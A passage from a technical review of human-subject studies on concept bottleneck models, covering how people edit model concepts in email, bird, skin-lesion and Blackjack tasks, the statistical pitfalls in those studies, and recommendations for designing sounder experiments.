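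- The effect of wrong corrections, concentrated on the concepts that people find hardest.
- A separate curve for images from a new source, such as another hospital or camera.
- The time or number of checks that the improvement requires.

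## What happens when people make the corrections

Unlike software that fills in dataset labels, people make mistakes, change values just to see how the model reacts, and often leave the concepts alone. They also give the final answer themselves, so they can correct a concept and still choose the wrong class, or see from the concepts that the model is wrong and overrule it without correcting anything. The results below come from people unless labeled as simulated.

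### Emails and sparrows

The best evidence comes from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* by Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), which analysed data from 705 participants. Of these, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 judged whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person saw ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. Participants were not told whether their answers were correct.

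The model used six yes-or-no concepts for each task, three indicating each class. They included "time pressure" and "reply request" for emails, and "striped chest" and "white throat" for sparrows. Participants worked with one of four levels of support. At the last level, they could click on a concept to switch it on or off and see the new prediction.

| Support | Emails | Birds | Birds, when the model was right |
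|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Predicted label only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

Someone who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 80%, so the best groups beat the model by only about 3 points. Every kind of support was significantly better than none on emails, but on birds only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group with no support. Neither concept group was significantly more accurate overall than the group that saw only the label, which is the comparison that matters to a developer choosing between a CBM and an ordinary network. Being able to edit the concepts also made no measurable difference.

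Concepts helped people catch the model's mistakes on emails. When the model was wrong, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

The two concept groups also received instructions that described all six features, gave the class each one indicated and, for the sparrows, showed where on the bird to look. The other groups had only the example photographs of each species that everyone saw. A beginner could identify birds from the feature list and ignore the model, so some of the benefit on birds may come from the list.

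### What people changed

People mostly changed values that were wrong. On birds, they edited 33% of the concepts the model had detected wrongly and 5% of those it had right. On emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. They left most of the wrong values unchanged, so an intervention curve computed by correcting every concept describes a much more thorough user than most of these participants.

About a third of the people who could edit the features never did (31 of 87 on emails and 30 of 86 on birds). The instructions asked them to adjust the features to match their own view, even when they agreed with the predicted label.

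On birds, people were right in 88% of the cases where they edited something and 79% of the cases where they didn't. On emails, editing made no significant difference (82% and 83%). Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs are more likely to help when people find the task difficult and the concepts are easy to identify.

A simulated test in their supplement suggests another explanation. Replacing all six predicted concepts with dataset labels raised the bird model's accuracy from 81.4% to 100%, but raised the email model's only from 92.3% to about 93%, so even perfect corrections could hardly have improved the email model. A builder should run this simulation before recruiting participants, because a study with people can't show much benefit if the label predictor is barely more accurate with correct concepts.

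The researchers also renamed some of the bird concepts to make them easier to understand, and in two cases the new name changed the meaning. Participants saw "crested head" for a concept the encoder had learned as "brown crown", and "warm-coloured eyebrow" for one it had learned as the colour of the nape (the back of the neck). Someone who correctly removed a crest was therefore changing a value that the encoder had learned as a colour.

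### Did editing help, or did better participants edit?

When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never edited, accuracy in the editable group rose to 86% on birds, significantly higher than with the label alone (p = .049, just under the usual threshold of .05). But this compares people who chose to make an effort with everyone in the label-only group, careless or not.

The researchers acknowledge this self-selection but think it unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same exclusion did not bring a comparable improvement on emails. Their tables weaken this argument. After the exclusion, the odds ratio for a right answer in the editable group, compared with having no support, rose from 1.65 to 2.04 on emails (about 24%) and from 1.98 to 2.69 on birds (about 36%).

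The rise on emails is hard to attribute to editing, since people were no more accurate on the emails where they edited. More likely, the people who edited were already more careful or more skilled. This could also explain much of the rise on birds.

A fairer estimate keeps everyone in the group to which they were assigned. If the option to edit affects only the people who use it, its average effect on them is the difference between the groups divided by the share who edited:

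$$\frac{83\% - 82\%}{56/86} \approx 1.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

This compares editable with fixed concepts on birds. The published averages are rounded, so the true difference could be zero or about twice as large. Even after the exclusion, the difference between these two groups was far from significant (p = .710).

The comparison between cases with and without edits is better evidence that editing helps, because the analysis accounts for differences in skill between people and in difficulty between photographs. The result held when the researchers looked only at people who edited at least once. But people may choose to edit when they can see and understand the bird best, and they would probably do better in those cases anyway. To rule this out, researchers would have to decide at random when people can edit.

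Uneven exclusions for inattention are a further problem. In the bird study, 196 people failed an attention check, of whom 130 had no support and only 9 had editable concepts. The researchers suggest that people without support weren't used to reading text on the screen and missed the instructions hidden there. To fill the depleted groups, they assigned the last 151 recruits to particular conditions instead of at random. Restricting the analysis to the first 400 recruits did not change the results, but this doesn't correct for the uneven exclusions.

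### Following the model when it is wrong

When people classified birds, the model's support made them more accurate if the model was right and probably less accurate if it was wrong. Judging from the averages, people without support were right about 70% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 50–55% for people shown the label or fixed concepts. People who could edit the concepts were right 60% of the time. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple tests, and they come from only four photographs that the model misclassified. But they fit a common form of over-reliance, in which people abandon a right answer because the model disagrees.

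Concepts can also make people trust a correct prediction too little. In an exploratory analysis of the bird study, people with fixed concepts tended to reject correct predictions more often as the number of visible concept errors grew, while people who could edit the concepts did not. The difference between the groups was significant (p = .042), but neither group's trend was significant on its own.

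The groups differed less in their questionnaire answers, and overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups with support. People who edited concepts gave a lower rating than the label-only group on one of eight questions, which asked whether the system could do better than a novice. They had looked most closely at the model's mistakes, so their lower rating may have been justified. People were more confident with editable concepts than with no support on the bird task, but not on the email task.

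### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested experts and lay people in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model had 22 concepts and was right on 70% of the images. Participants could set any concept between 0 and 1 with a slider, and some also saw saliency maps.

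Seven of the twelve people moved a slider. Their average accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 78.0% for the other five. With so few people, the study could have missed a large benefit or a large harm.

The second experiment had 104 Blackjack players, mostly university staff and students. The concepts described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand, and the label was the best move. One version of the model was 98.9% accurate. The other had learned different designs for the aces and sevens, which lowered its accuracy to 81.3%. The table shows the players' accuracy, excluding the groups with saliency maps.

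| What the player had | Accurate model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Fixed concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders, but never used them | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders, and used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Fixed concepts improved accuracy compared with the predicted move alone (p = .042, one-sided test). Players who used the sliders did well with the weaker model, but across both models they were not significantly more accurate than players who had sliders and didn't use them (p = .195) or players who had no sliders (p = .27). Each group had only 13 people, and splitting the slider groups by whether players used the sliders left even fewer in each comparison.

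People's corrections often improved the concept values without improving the model's predictions. On the skin images and with the weaker Blackjack model, corrections mostly raised the precision and recall of the concept values or left them about the same. But the model's own label accuracy rose only with the weaker Blackjack model. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models weigh concepts differently from people.

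People may do better when they are the authority on the concepts. Furby and colleagues describe a text recommender by Mysore, Jasim and colleagues (2023) in which users edited the concepts in their own profiles, and recommendations became 20–47% more accurate. Users know their own interests better than any dataset label can describe them, an advantage lay people don't have when they look at a sparrow.

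### When an edit is only an experiment

Furby and colleagues counted an edit as an error correction if the person changed the concept only once for that item and moved its slider to within 0.1 of either end. They classed any other edit as a "feature adjustment", made by someone who was unsure or wanted to see how the prediction would change.

By this definition, 45 of the 93 edits to skin images and 160 of the 243 edits in Blackjack were adjustments. With the accurate Blackjack model, 73 of 84 edits were adjustments. That model had already identified 99.8% of the concepts correctly, so nearly any lasting change made a value worse. The fall in its accuracy after edits is therefore little evidence of how well people correct mistakes.

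Players also explored less as the games went on. They made fewer edits to correctly predicted concepts, but kept making about two edits per case when concepts were wrong. This is consistent with players first learning how the model responds and then correcting only what they needed to, although some of the novelty may also have worn off.

People may mistakenly act on the model's answer to a hypothetical question. Suppose a blackjack player has 16 and the model recommends taking another card. Out of curiosity, the player enters 18 and sees the recommendation change to "stand". The player then stands on 16, following advice that was sensible for 18. An interface can reduce this risk by separating a "what if" mode from actual corrections, keeping the original prediction visible, and clearing trial values before the final answer.

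Furby and colleagues checked for over-trust by measuring how often people agreed with the model. The experts agreed with it 81.8% of the time on skin images that nobody edited, although it was right on only 70% of the images in the study. They agreed with its original prediction 65.6% of the time on images they did edit. The researchers conclude that editing helped people judge how far to trust the model, but people may have edited because they already disagreed with it.

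In Blackjack, players agreed with the model more often with edits (86.7% compared with 77.1%), but accuracy improved only with the weaker model. The researchers see a risk of over-trust. Their measure of agreement exaggerates the rise because it counts a match with any prediction the model made along the way, and a player who tries several values sees more predictions that could match their move. Counting only the final prediction, agreement with edits was 83.3%.

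### Answers from people who aren't sure

The participants with on-off buttons could not indicate how sure they were. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 people to describe two bird photographs each. For each of the 28 concept groups, such as wing colour, they selected the plausible values and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. The study collected 4,984 answers, about half of them for photographs the models had misclassified.

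The researchers later fed these recorded answers into trained models. People supplied the values, but software chose which concepts to correct, and nobody saw the models' predictions.

People tended to give probabilities that were too low for unlikely values and too high for likely ones, and 0 and 100 were their most common answers. The researchers measured this with the expected calibration error. It groups answers with similar stated probabilities and compares each group's average probability with the share that turned out to be correct:

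$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{share correct}_b - \text{average probability}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Most people had a low error, but easy answers make the error misleadingly low. Suppose 80% of someone's answers are zeros for colours that are plainly absent, all of them correct. For the rest, the person says 90% but is right only 60% of the time. The error is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, even though the answers that matter are off by 30 percentage points.

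The ground truth in this comparison is also uncertain because Collins and colleagues used species-level labels. A person who correctly described an unusual bird could be marked wrong.

CEMs handled these answers badly. Some answers fixed a wrong prediction, but others made a right one wrong, even when the selection rule had access to which correction would help most. Training on uncertain concept labels recovered part of the lost accuracy. In simulations, moderate uncertainty in training worked best, and too much reduced accuracy.

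Asking people to choose a confidence level does not solve the problem. The original CUB annotators could choose "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", but these labels have to be converted into numbers for a model, and the number chosen for "probably" sometimes changed accuracy dramatically. The labels also don't show which alternatives a person considers possible. Someone who thinks a beak is probably dagger-shaped may think it could be pointed but be certain that it isn't rounded. Spreading the doubt over every beak shape made corrections much less effective.

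An interface should therefore let people mark the plausible alternatives. A builder can also use practice items with known answers to adjust for overconfidence. If a person is right on 80% of the answers they call certain, the model could receive 0.8 instead of 1 for those answers. The practice results could also help train a deferring CBM, which requests input only where the person is likely to do better than the model.

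### Corrections in a hierarchy

No published study appears to have tested whether people correct concepts better in a hierarchy than in a flat list. Hill and colleagues leave the effect on cognitive load to a future study, and the raters recruited by Xie and colleagues made no corrections. For *CFM*, paid workers rated the relation between pairs of concepts on a five-point scale, which tests whether a hierarchy makes sense without testing whether people can use it.

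*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) provides the closest evidence on sub-concepts. Volunteers looked for the image that didn't belong in a group, and they could find it for both concepts and sub-concepts, so both kinds of group were coherent. Non-experts found sub-concepts slightly easier to understand, but the difference wasn't significant for experts. When asked which of two groups of images was more coherent, both experts and non-experts chose the sub-concept's group more often.

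These results suggest that people can recognise sub-concepts, but to correct them, a person also has to find the right branch, choose a level and notice what else the model has changed. If marking onions as present also switches off carrots, a person can see this at once in a flat list but may miss it if the branch is collapsed.

A test should therefore vary the display and the update rule separately. Half the participants would see a flat list of concepts, and half would see the same concepts in a hierarchy. Within each half, correcting a concept would also update related concepts for some people but not for others. If a hierarchy saves time only when related concepts are updated, the benefit comes from the update rule, and a builder could use that rule with a flat list.

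### How to design a sound study

The groups should differ by one thing at a time. Five groups would separate the effects that the email and bird studies left mixed together:

| Group | What comparing it with the row above shows |
|---|---|
| No support | – |
| Predicted label | Whether the model's answer helps |
| Label and a guide to the features | Whether learning the features helps |
| Label, guide and fixed concepts | Whether seeing the model's concepts helps |
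| Label, guide and editable concepts | Whether being able to correct them helps |

The sample size should follow from the smallest difference that would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% level, each group needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \cdot \frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}$$

people, where $m$ is the number of items per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's results on different items. With ten items and an assumed correlation of 0.1, detecting a rise from 79% to 83% takes about 290 people per group. Detecting a rise from 82% to 83% takes about 4,300. Bogani and colleagues aimed for 85 per group, based on a calculation for a different effect, so their study could easily have missed a small benefit from editing. Testing several comparisons requires larger samples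 still.

The study also needs enough items, especially ones the model gets wrong. More participants can't make up for having only four misclassified birds. Where experts are scarce, each can work with fixed concepts on some cases and editable concepts on others, in random order. The feature guide can't be tested this way, because people can't forget what they have read.

Participants should give a first answer before they see the model's. Researchers can then count how often people switch from right to wrong when the model is wrong, and how often they keep a wrong answer when the model is right. Overall agreement doesn't separate these two failures from cases where the person and the model were both right. Asking for a first answer may make people rely less on the model, so every group should give one.

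A study should count the wrong concept values that people fix, the right ones they break, and the wrong ones they leave unchanged. Comparing these corrections with simulated ones on the same items shows whether a poor result comes from the people or from the label predictor. The study should also record time per item and cognitive load, as *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) did in a timed image-classification task with AI advice.

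A separate task can test whether people can spot the model's errors from its concepts. In *Clarity* (2026), participants saw only the active concepts, coloured by whether they supported or opposed the prediction, and judged whether the model was right. The display could show up to 70 concepts, far more than most people want to see, so a builder should run this test with the same list that users will see.

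Researchers should plan training and exclusions as carefully as the study groups. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), a preregistered study of AI alerts, gave participants two practice trials and comprehension questions before the main task. *When Thinking Pays Off* excluded anyone who failed its comprehension check twice. A check like this can't remove more people from one group than from another if they take it before random assignment. Later attention checks should look the same in every group, and researchers should publish the number of failures in each.

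The main analysis should include everyone who passed the first check, whether or not they edited anything. To learn how editing affects people who wouldn't choose to do it, the researchers can ask a random half of the group that can edit to review every concept before answering. Comparing the two halves shows whether prompting people to check the concepts improves their decisions.
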